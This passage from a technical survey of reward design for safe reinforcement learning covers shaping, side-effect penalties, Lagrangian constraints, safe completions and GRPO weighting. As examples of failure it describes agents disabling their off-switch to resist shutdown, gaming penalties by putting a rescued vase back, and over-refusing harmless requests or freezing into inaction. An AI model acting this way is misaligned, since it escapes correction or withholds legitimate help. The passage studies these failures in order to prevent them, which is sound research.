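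Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, shows the difference on a short line of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If each step towards the goal gives an extra 3, one step forward and one step back total 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent gains by repeating them for ever. If the extra reward instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each state towards the goal, the step forward adds 3 and the step back subtracts 3. The two steps then total −2, the same as without shaping.

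The same cancellation happens along any path. In the discounted sum of the extra rewards, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Only the potentials of the first state and the last state, reached after T steps, remain. For example, if γ = 0.9 and an agent passes through states with potentials 2, 5, 3 and 0, the extra rewards are 2.5, −2.3 and −3, and their discounted sum is 2.5 − 2.07 − 2.43 = −2. An agent that goes directly from the first state to the last also gets −2. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode can end, shaping changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. If a crash and a success ended with different potentials, the remaining term for the last state would favour one of them.

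Shaping also lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s). This leaves the advantages unchanged, and the policy-gradient update too if the agent knows the advantages exactly, so any benefit must come from better estimates during learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting the agent's value estimates at the potential, so a good potential is a good first guess at each state's value.

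A poor guess may not help much. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the benefit depends on the agent's initial estimates and on the task's own rewards. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms barely sped up learning compared with ordinary shaping, but were much less sensitive to their weights. The guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examines when the guarantee still holds in systems that change the shaping, reuse old experience or rescale rewards.

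Ng and colleagues also show that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other kind of added reward can change the best policy. A safety penalty is meant to change it. Suppose a designer wrote the vase penalty as a potential, with −w for every state in which a vase is broken and 0 at the end of the run. Without discounting, the courier would lose w when the vase broke and get w back at the door. The short route would be worth 8 for any w, so the best policy would still break vases.

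### Penalties for side effects

The vase penalty requires the designer to know about vases. Real environments contain far more things to damage than anyone can list, and some damage shows up only later. Researchers have therefore tried to penalise side effects in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reward at each step as

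r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from s′, and β is the weight. The weight allows some damage when the task is worth it. For example, an agent making an omelette should break eggs, but an agent crossing a room should go around a vase.

A simple measure of deviation is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. The trouble is that the penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so a hundred broken vases cost no more than one. Relative reachability instead counts the states that the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent is already at y, less if getting from x to y takes longer, and 0 if it is impossible. The deviation is the average loss over all states s in the set S:

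d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

In a room with three vases, where only the condition of the vases matters and travel time doesn't count, there are eight combinations of whole and broken vases. The robot can reach all eight while every vase is whole, four after one breakage, two after two, and only one after three. The deviations from the undamaged room after each breakage are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. More damage produces a larger deviation, but in this example each further vase adds half as much as the one before.

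Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. The designer supplies N auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could obtain on that function after taking action a. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the reward is

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

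The idea is that breaking equipment or blocking a corridor interferes with many goals, probably including any the designer forgot to specify. In the tests, five random functions were enough.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that is about to be switched off could disable the switch, which would make it better able to pursue every auxiliary goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising all change can also discourage useful changes.

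### What to compare the world with

The state of the world when the agent started is an obvious baseline, but penalizing every difference from it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that would happen anyway. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that nobody would eat it.

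Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes this incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo good work. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

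With the stepwise inaction baseline, the present state is compared with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in the last step only. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

With this baseline, however, delayed damage can go unpenalized. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. By the time it breaks, doing nothing in the last step would no longer have saved it, so the vase is broken in the baseline too. Both research groups therefore simulate the agent doing nothing from the actual state and from the baseline state onward, and compare the resulting futures. This requires a model that can predict the environment.

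Turner and colleagues calculate how much a comparison without such simulations can understate the effect of an action. Suppose the agent will be switched off in two steps unless it disables the switch, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Doing nothing now is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the calculation assumes that the agent will disable the switch at the next step. The difference, before scaling, is exactly 1. If disabling the switch is instead compared with an actual shutdown, the difference is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the tests.

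Doing nothing is not always safe either. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) give the example of driving a car, where an agent penalised for deviating from inaction might take its hands off the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, where inaction always leads to a crash, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that these baselines are reference points for measuring impact, not standards of good performance.

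### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines in three gridworlds. In the third, the agent has to move a box to reach its goal, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. The table gives the results for relative reachability with discounting:

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
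|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent never acts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent does nothing in the last step | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A badly chosen baseline caused harm that an agent without any penalty mostly avoided. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and reported the results for the best one. They could identify the best value because they had a separate score for safe behaviour, which a designer facing unknown side effects would lack.

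Turner and colleagues tested five gridworlds, in which agents could trap a crate, bump into a person, disable an off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt or stop a moving pallet. Attainable utility preservation avoided all five problems when the agent planned ahead with a perfect model of the environment. The model-free version disabled the off-switch unless λ was above 1.

At that weight the agent never reaches the goal, because the net reward for doing so is negative. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and with it all the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, so the scaled penalty equals λ and the net reward is 1 − λ. When λ was too small, the agent began to trap the crate again. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, so that any mistake is on the cautious side. This makes sense only where inaction is safe.

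### Results in SafeLife

SafeLife is a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building patterns or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns have no effect on the task reward, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs them.

Wainwright and Eckersley gave agents a penalty of λ whenever a cell changed from its starting value and returned the same amount if the cell changed back. Without discounting, the total penalty is λ times the number of cells that differ from their starting values at the end of the episode. The rule works like potential-based shaping, except that the remaining penalty is not returned when the episode ends, so it can change the best policy. In levels where nothing changed by itself, λ = 1 gave a good compromise, although safety remained poor. At that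 weight, the penalty for altering a cell equals the reward for removing a red one. With larger penalties, the agents tended towards inaction and never completed their goals. In a task where they only had to find the exit, even mild penalties almost completely prevented success without improving the safety score.

The starting-state baseline worked poorly in levels where cells appeared at random. Agents received large penalties soon after each level began, which discouraged them from starting new levels. In an otherwise empty area, an agent would destroy the source of new cells rather than let it create patterns.

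The discount factor was hard to set because agents lose the points for a finished pattern if it later falls apart. With a high discount factor, later losses tended to cancel the gains, and agents explored poorly. With a low one, agents focused so much on avoiding immediate losses that they often got stuck holding a pattern together. Wainwright and Eckersley settled on 0.97.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, brought attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, produced by a network that compresses the agent's view into one number. They compared it with the standard algorithm PPO without a side-effect penalty:

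| Task | Task reward compared with PPO | Side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy levels | Higher | 28% |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Building patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building patterns with randomly appearing cells | 11% higher | 39% |

The higher rewards are surprising because a penalty cannot raise the task reward of the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also helped the agents learn by acting as reward shaping. Agents trained with a starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects in the second and third tasks, where the environment would not have changed on its own, but they usually earned nothing in the fourth.

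The weight again had a narrow useful range. The main experiments used a final λ of 0.1, approached gradually during training. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether. These weights are not comparable with the gridworld ones, because the SafeLife version leaves out the scaling. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training. In a separate experiment, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels.

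### Later work on side effects

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that rises after each harmful outcome and falls after safe ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes. This leaves the agent freer to make beneficial changes, but the penalty no longer protects against the agent disabling an off-switch.

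*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applies a side-effect penalty to language-model agents that ask one another for favours, some of which harm a team that is not present. The penalty covers only this known kind of harm, which is an easier case than side effects in general. Among the favours designed as traps, the share that caused harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5 per cent of favours instead of 77.5. In an alternative approach, agents received automatic reports of the errors their earlier actions had caused for others. The results suggest that such reports can help agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways.

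## Adding, multiplying, constraining and ranking terms

No choice of weights lets a weighted sum select every sensible compromise. Suppose a designer has three policies, each scored for task success and safety:

| Policy | Task | Safety | Sum with equal weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

If task success has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the reckless policy scores 10w, the idle policy 10(1 − w) and the balanced policy 4. Either the reckless or the idle policy always scores at least 5, so the balanced policy never scores highest. It does score highest if the task and safety scores are multiplied instead, because each of the other policies scores 0 on one of them.

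The general reason is geometric. If each policy is plotted as a point, with task success on one axis and safety on the other, policies with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means moving that line outwards until it touches the last point. The line can reach points where the trade-off curve bulges outwards, but not where it dents inwards, which researchers call a concave stretch. Even a policy on a shallow bulge is hard to reach. One scoring (5.1, 5.1) maximises the sum only if w lies between 0.49 and 0.51, so a small change in the weights moves the agent from one extreme to the other.

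The dent matters only if every run has to be acceptable. An agent that flips a coin before each run to decide whether to act recklessly or idly averages (5, 5), which is better than the balanced policy on both scores. An owner who cares only about long-run averages therefore loses nothing if a weighted sum never selects the balanced policy. But if the owner needs each run to be both useful and safe, the coin-flipper fails every time. The designer must then multiply the scores within each run, which gives the coin-flipper 0, rather than multiply its average scores, which would give it 25.

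### Rewarding help only as far as it is safe

OpenAI multiplies reward terms when it trains language models on sensitive requests. Its earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this approach was brittle. The model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the question was worded neutrally, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

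The newer method scores the answer instead. One model rates its safety s from 0 to 1, another rates its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. Some invented scores show how the product differs from a sum:

| Answer | h | s | Sum with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
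| Complete dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Detailed answer of borderline safety | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Safe overview with alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

When the terms are multiplied, raising h by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward for a safe answer, 0.05 for a borderline one and nothing for a seriously unsafe one. A safe but useless answer also gets little reward, so the model gains almost nothing from refusing everything.

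Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two similar models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Comparison | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
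| Matched models | Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched models | Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, automatic graders rated the matched model safer with the method on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. The remaining failures tended to be milder. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

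These results support the method as a whole but do not show how much the multiplication contributed, because the matched models also learned from different example answers and neither used a weighted sum of the same two scores.

If the terms are multiplied and every answer the model tries is seriously unsafe, all the answers score 0 and the model can't learn from the reward which ones are better. OpenAI's preliminary training on example answers should make this less common. The factors must also not be negative, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one.

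Multiplying by a safety score doesn't stop a model from refusing everything unless helpfulness is also in the product. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) multiplied a check on the answer's format by a safety score for harmful prompts and by a helpfulness score for harmless ones. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, a refusal earned the full reward on every prompt. The reward soon stopped rising, the answers became short and the model began to refuse harmless requests. The researchers restored the balance by adding harmless prompts, including some that only sounded dangerous.

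### Penalties inside a product

Multiplication can also weaken a penalty when it is most needed. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk and use its arm under lunar gravity. When the robot exceeds a safety limit, their algorithm multiplies the reward at that step and all later ones by 1 − δ. The number δ grows with the size of the violation, up to a maximum of 0.25 for soft limits such as walking speed, and is 1 for hard limits such as falling over.

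Robot designers usually add a penalty for high power use. Suppose the robot earns a task reward of 1 at some step and gets a power penalty of 3, for a total of −2. If it also exceeds a soft limit by enough to make δ = 0.25, the total rises to 0.75 × −2 = −1.5. If it breaks a hard limit, the total rises to 0 and all later penalties disappear. When the task reward is larger than the power penalty, a violation lowers the total but still reduces the power penalty. Violent movements tend to use a lot of power and to exceed limits on torque and speed, so the power penalty is reduced when it matters most.

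Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with a bonus for low power use, exp(−power/μ), where μ sets the scale. Every term is now positive or zero, so breaking a limit can only reduce the total. The multiplication still shrinks the bonus during a violation, which gives the robot less reason to save power at that point. This argument is based on the formula, and the experiments do not test it. They compare different sets of limits and do not include a robot trained with the old kind of penalty.

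The study also uses saturation to guide the robot from walking to reaching. The task reward is the product of two factors, one for placing the hand correctly and one for bringing the body near the target. Suppose the robot starts with a hand factor of 0.05 and a body factor of 0.2. The target is out of the arm's reach, so moving the arm achieves little. Walking closer can raise the body factor to 1, which multiplies the reward by five. Within a set distance of the target, the body factor stays at 1, so only better hand placement can raise the reward further.

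So the robot walks first and then reaches in every episode, without a separate rule for switching. The cap on the body factor is essential because if the reward kept rising as the body approached, the robot would stand on top of the target, where its arm could not reach comfortably. On easy terrain, the hand ended up an average of 3.2 cm from its target position.

### Limiting how far one score can offset another

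Designers can keep the sum and transform each score before adding it, so that improvements matter less once a score is good. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, do this for reward models trained on human comparisons. In such models, the difference between two answers' rewards gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other. The researchers choose a reference answer with reward r_ref and replace the reward r by

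u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is the same function as in DPO. The new reward is the logarithm of the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the sum of two transformed rewards measures the chance that an answer beats the reference on both qualities, provided that people judge the qualities independently.

Wang and colleagues give an example with two answers:

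| Answer | Chance of beating the reference on quality A | On quality B | Sum of raw rewards | Chance of beating it on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Uneven | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The answers have equal raw sums because an excellent score on B fully makes up for a poor one on A. The transformed sum favours the answer with even scores on A and B by a factor of 1.8.

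The transform also limits the reward for improving answers that are already good. Suppose the penalty for drifting from the earlier model has a weight of 1. If an answer's chance of beating the reference rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the raw reward makes the optimal model about ten times as likely to give it, while the transformed reward makes it only 1 per cent more likely. People would barely notice such an improvement, and a reward model may not measure it reliably.

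In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed sum beat the best of nine weighted sums at producing answers that were both more helpful and more harmless than the original model's. This held at every level of drift from the original model. Models trained on one transformed reward at a time also relied less on tricks that raise reward-model scores, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

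The designer still has to choose the reference answers, which work much like weights. A low reference for helpfulness makes that term saturate early, and training then concentrates on harmlessness. When harmlessness is the only goal, a stock refusal can serve as the reference. For helpfulness, the researchers used a high percentile of the original model's answers.

A stricter rule, called maximin, counts only the lowest score. It would select the balanced policy at the start of this section, but it ignores any improvement in the other scores. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested gentler versions. Their most successful one transforms each score x into

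f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

The balanced policy then scores 2 ln 5 = 3.2, and each extreme policy scores ln 11 = 2.4. Losses count far more than gains, since a score of −3 becomes −19 and 20 becomes only 3.

Smith and colleagues compared this rule with a plain sum and with a method that secures a minimum level of safety before considering the task. They used four small gridworlds, with tasks such as delivering bottles without dropping them or moving a box without trapping it. They also multiplied either the task or the safety score by factors from 0.01 to 100, which for a plain sum is the same as changing the weights. The table gives average scores during learning:

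| Gridworld | Plain sum | Sum with the best weights tried | Soft maximin | Safety minimum first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.5 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.8 | 28.8 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| Doors | −0.5 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Box pushing | −15.0 | 10.9 | −10.3 | 10.8 |

Soft maximin did much better than the plain sum in the environments with breakable bottles and doors, but a sum with well-chosen weights did about as well or better in every environment. This is partly because the score used to judge the agents is itself a weighted sum of task success and safety, so it cannot show the benefit of a compromise that no weighted sum selects. Soft maximin also remained sensitive to scale. In the box-pushing world its score rose from −10.3 to 10.9 when the researchers multiplied the safety score by ten.

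### Letting a limit set the weight

A designer often knows how much harm is acceptable but not which penalty would achieve it. A constrained Markov decision process lets the designer state the limit directly. The agent's task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected task return of policy π, J_C is its expected total cost, such as the number of broken vases, and d is the limit.

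The most common way to solve this problem introduces a penalty weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and combines everything into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d]

The goal is to find the policy that maximises L when λ, which cannot be negative, is chosen to minimise it. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy stays below the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, which leaves only the task return. The best policy therefore earns as much task return as it can within the limit.

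In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and taking a small step in λ that reduces L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so the step is

λ ← max(0, λ + α[J_C(π) − d])

where α is the step size. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

Suppose the courier robot may break at most one vase in 20 runs. The short route, with a breakage rate of 0.2, is again worth 8 − 0.2λ, and the long route is worth 6. λ starts at 0, α is 6, and after each update the robot immediately takes whichever route is worth more. On the short route the breakage rate exceeds the limit by 0.15, so λ rises by 0.9 per update. After 12 updates λ reaches 10.8 and the robot switches to the long route. The breakage rate is then 0.05 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.3 per update. After three updates λ is 9.9, and the robot switches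 back to the short route. The next update returns λ to 10.8.

From then on, the robot takes the short route in every fourth round. Its long-run breakage rate is exactly 0.05, but the rate in any single round is either 0.2 or 0. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment may get a robot that breaks four times as many vases as allowed. Fixing λ at 10 doesn't solve this, because no fixed penalty makes the right mixture of routes the only optimal choice.

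Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe the same difficulties in general terms in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Under suitable conditions, the average of the policies and weights over training converges to a solution, but the final policy and weights may not. Constrained problems can also require a policy that chooses actions at random, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning problems always have an optimal deterministic policy.

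Real agents change their behaviour gradually, which makes the swings larger. If the courier keeps to the short route for ten more updates after λ passes 10, λ climbs to 19.8. It then takes 33 updates to fall below 10 again, and the courier is more cautious than necessary during that time. Moskovitz and colleagues found that their weights could stay high too long after the agent met a limit and low too long after it broke one. They reduced the problem by giving earlier updates little influence on the current one and by keeping the weights within a fixed range. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel used a method from control engineering to make the penalty weight also respond to the current size of the excess and to whether it is growing.

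Adjustable weights have nevertheless outperformed at least one more elaborate method. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released the Safety Gym tasks and found that standard algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier kept to cost limits better than constrained policy optimisation, which tries to respect the limit at every update. But Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, lists weak compliance and unstable oscillation as frequent faults of Lagrangian methods, and develops alternatives for agents that run indefinitely and for episodes of fixed length.

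The lunar robot's method avoids a growing penalty weight by cutting future reward when the robot exceeds a limit. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues measured the share of time that 5,000 simulated robots spent beyond each soft limit:

| Limit | All limits enforced | Only hard limits enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.9% |
| Leg joint speed | 0% | 4.9% |
| Leg posture | 6.5% | 38.6% |
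| Walking speed | 11.6% | 22.7% |
| Foot slipping | 2.5% | 4.3% |

With all limits enforced, no robot broke a hard limit. Robots broke the soft limit on walking speed because of the task's distances and time limit. At 0.25 metres per second, the maximum allowed, a robot can cover 2.5 metres in a ten-second episode, which is exactly the distance to the farthest targets. The robot has to exceed the limit or miss some of them, and a violation is sometimes worthwhile because it loses the robot at most a quarter of its future reward. A soft limit is therefore still a penalty that the robot can weigh against reward, although the designer states it in metres per second. The study does not include a robot trained with Lagrange multipliers, so its results cannot show which method works better.

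Both methods affect the order in which the agent learns. A multiplier that starts at zero lets the agent learn the task first and raises the penalty only in response to violations. In the courier example, the penalty does not affect the choice of route for the first 12 rounds, then changes it completely. A real agent might take much longer to abandon a habit, but the multiplier keeps rising until the agent does, unless the designer has capped it.

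### Constrained training of language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used a Lagrange multiplier to train a language model. People compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, which gives unsafe answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones. They then trained the language model to maximise average reward while keeping average cost below a limit.

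Annotators also agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately: on 69 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 67 per cent of safety comparisons, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful but improved much less in harmlessness.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. These gains cannot all be attributed to the adjustable weight, because the researchers also added new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers before the second and third rounds. They tested the adjustable weight more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the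 expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, used as a judge, still preferred the model trained with the adjustable weight.

The limit on average cost lets very safe answers make up for a very harmful one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average zero. Dai and colleagues first aim to keep every answer safe, but adopt the average because the stricter version is hard to train. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts an answer as safe only if its own cost is zero or less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit, and proposes a limit that holds with high probability.

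The update rule can also slow the response to new harm. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that process images, updates the weight by

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ J_C

where J_C is positive when the average cost is too high. This keeps λ positive, but the percentage change depends on λ itself. If αJ_C = 0.1, a weight of 1 grows by about 10 per cent in one update, and a weight of 0.1 by only 1 per cent. A model that has behaved well for a long time may therefore have a small penalty weight that recovers slowly when harmful answers return.

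Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to stop a model from scoring too high on its rewards. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for matching the wording of a reference reply and another for matching its intent. Beyond a certain point, raising either reward made the replies worse on other measures of quality. They estimated those points and trained the model to reach them while staying as close as possible to its original behaviour. In the most successful version, the weight on a reward could become negative, so the model lost reward for overshooting.

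This version produced better replies than fixed weights chosen from ten trial runs, and its performance held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10 per cent too high or too low reduced quality. Finding the right targets required either extra training runs or repeated checks against the true measure of quality. That measure was itself an average of automatic scores, and the experiments covered only two rewards and one small model.

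Later methods handle the trade-off differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer. Agnihotri's method maximises one quality of a language model's answers and keeps the others above adjustable thresholds.

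### Ranking objectives

A designer who considers safety more important than any amount of task success can rank the objectives. The agent maximises the top objective and uses the next one only to choose among policies that are equally good on the first. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

Ranking works well for the ordinary courier. The long route and stopping at once both break no vases, so they tie on safety, and the agent then prefers the long route because it earns more delivery reward. The designer needs no penalty weight, and multiplying the delivery reward by a thousand would not change the result.

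But exact ties are rare. If the long route breaks a vase once in 10,000 runs, stopping is slightly safer, so the robot never delivers anything. The problem is worse with a neural network, because its estimated values for two equally safe actions will almost always differ slightly. The agent then chooses between them based on estimation error, and the lower objectives have no influence.

One option is to set a threshold beyond which more safety doesn't count. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári described ranked criteria with minimum levels in 1998, and Vamplew and colleagues later developed such methods for agents that should limit their side effects. The agent compares policies by min(safety, C), where C is the threshold, and considers the task only when these capped scores tie. With C = 4, the idle and balanced policies at the start of this section tie on safety at 4, and the agent chooses the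 balanced policy because it scores higher on the task. An agent with a threshold can therefore choose compromises that it wouldn't choose under any weighted sum.

Another reply is to allow slack, which means treating policies as tied if they are almost as safe as the safest one available. Slack and a threshold lead to different choices when the environment is more dangerous than the designer expected. Suppose a robot must make a delivery, and its safest route breaks a vase in 3 per cent of runs, while a much faster route breaks one in 3.5 per cent. If the threshold is 1 per cent, both routes fail it and the robot has to take the safest one, however slow it is. A slack of one percentage point lets it take the faster route. But slack also lets the robot accept extra risk where it could easily meet a strict standard. Small allowances can also add up, so an agent that gives up 0.01 of safety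 at each of 100 steps may lose 1 in total.

Skalse, Hammond, Griffin and Abate proved in 2022 that several learning algorithms for ranked objectives converge to policies that respect the ranking. Some of these algorithms narrow the choice of actions one objective at a time, allowing a little slack at each stage. Others treat the best achievable result on each higher-ranked objective as a constraint and enforce it with Lagrange multipliers. The guarantees depend on standard assumptions, which for the action-narrowing algorithms include storing a separate value for every action in every state. The guarantees do not automatically carry over to large neural networks.

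When a threshold applies to the total harm in an episode, the agent's state has to include the harm so far. For example, a driving agent may be allowed 2 units of risk on a journey and use both in the first half. If it looks only at future risk, it will allow itself another 2.

Ranking objectives can also slow learning of the lower-ranked one. In the breakable-bottles world, Smith and colleagues found that the agent with a safety minimum learned the delivery task slowly and unevenly while it was learning safety. The soft maximin agent made progress on both from the start, which explains most of the gap between their scores of 1.8 and 6.5. After 5,000 episodes, however, the two methods performed almost equally well, so in this small example, giving safety priority delayed learning of the task but did not permanently reduce performance.

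## How normalisation and easy terms change the weights

GRPO, short for group-relative policy optimisation, rescales rewards before a language model learns from them, and the rescaling can change how much each term counts. The algorithm standardises each answer's score within the group of answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose a group has two answers, and each can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 for following the required format. If the first answer fails both tests and the second passes one, the rewards are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer instead passes both tests, the rewards are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the advantages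 are still −0.71 and +0.71.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that satisfying two terms can count no more than satisfying one. Larger groups preserve some of the difference. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in a single group give advantages of −1, 0 and +1, so the best answer gets a higher advantage than the middle one. GRPO loses the difference when these two answers are in separate groups.

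### Effective weight within a group

When a designer adds up weighted terms and GRPO standardises the total, each term has an effective weight of

w × (spread of the term within the group) / (spread of the total within the group)

where w is the written weight and "spread" means standard deviation. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive this formula. All terms in a group share the same divisor, so their relative influence depends on written weight times spread.

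In a group of eight answers to one question, four are correct and earn 1 point each. One of the correct answers also breaks a safety rule and loses 1 point. Correctness has a spread of 0.53 and the penalty 0.35, so the penalty has about two thirds of the effective weight of correctness, although their written weights are equal.

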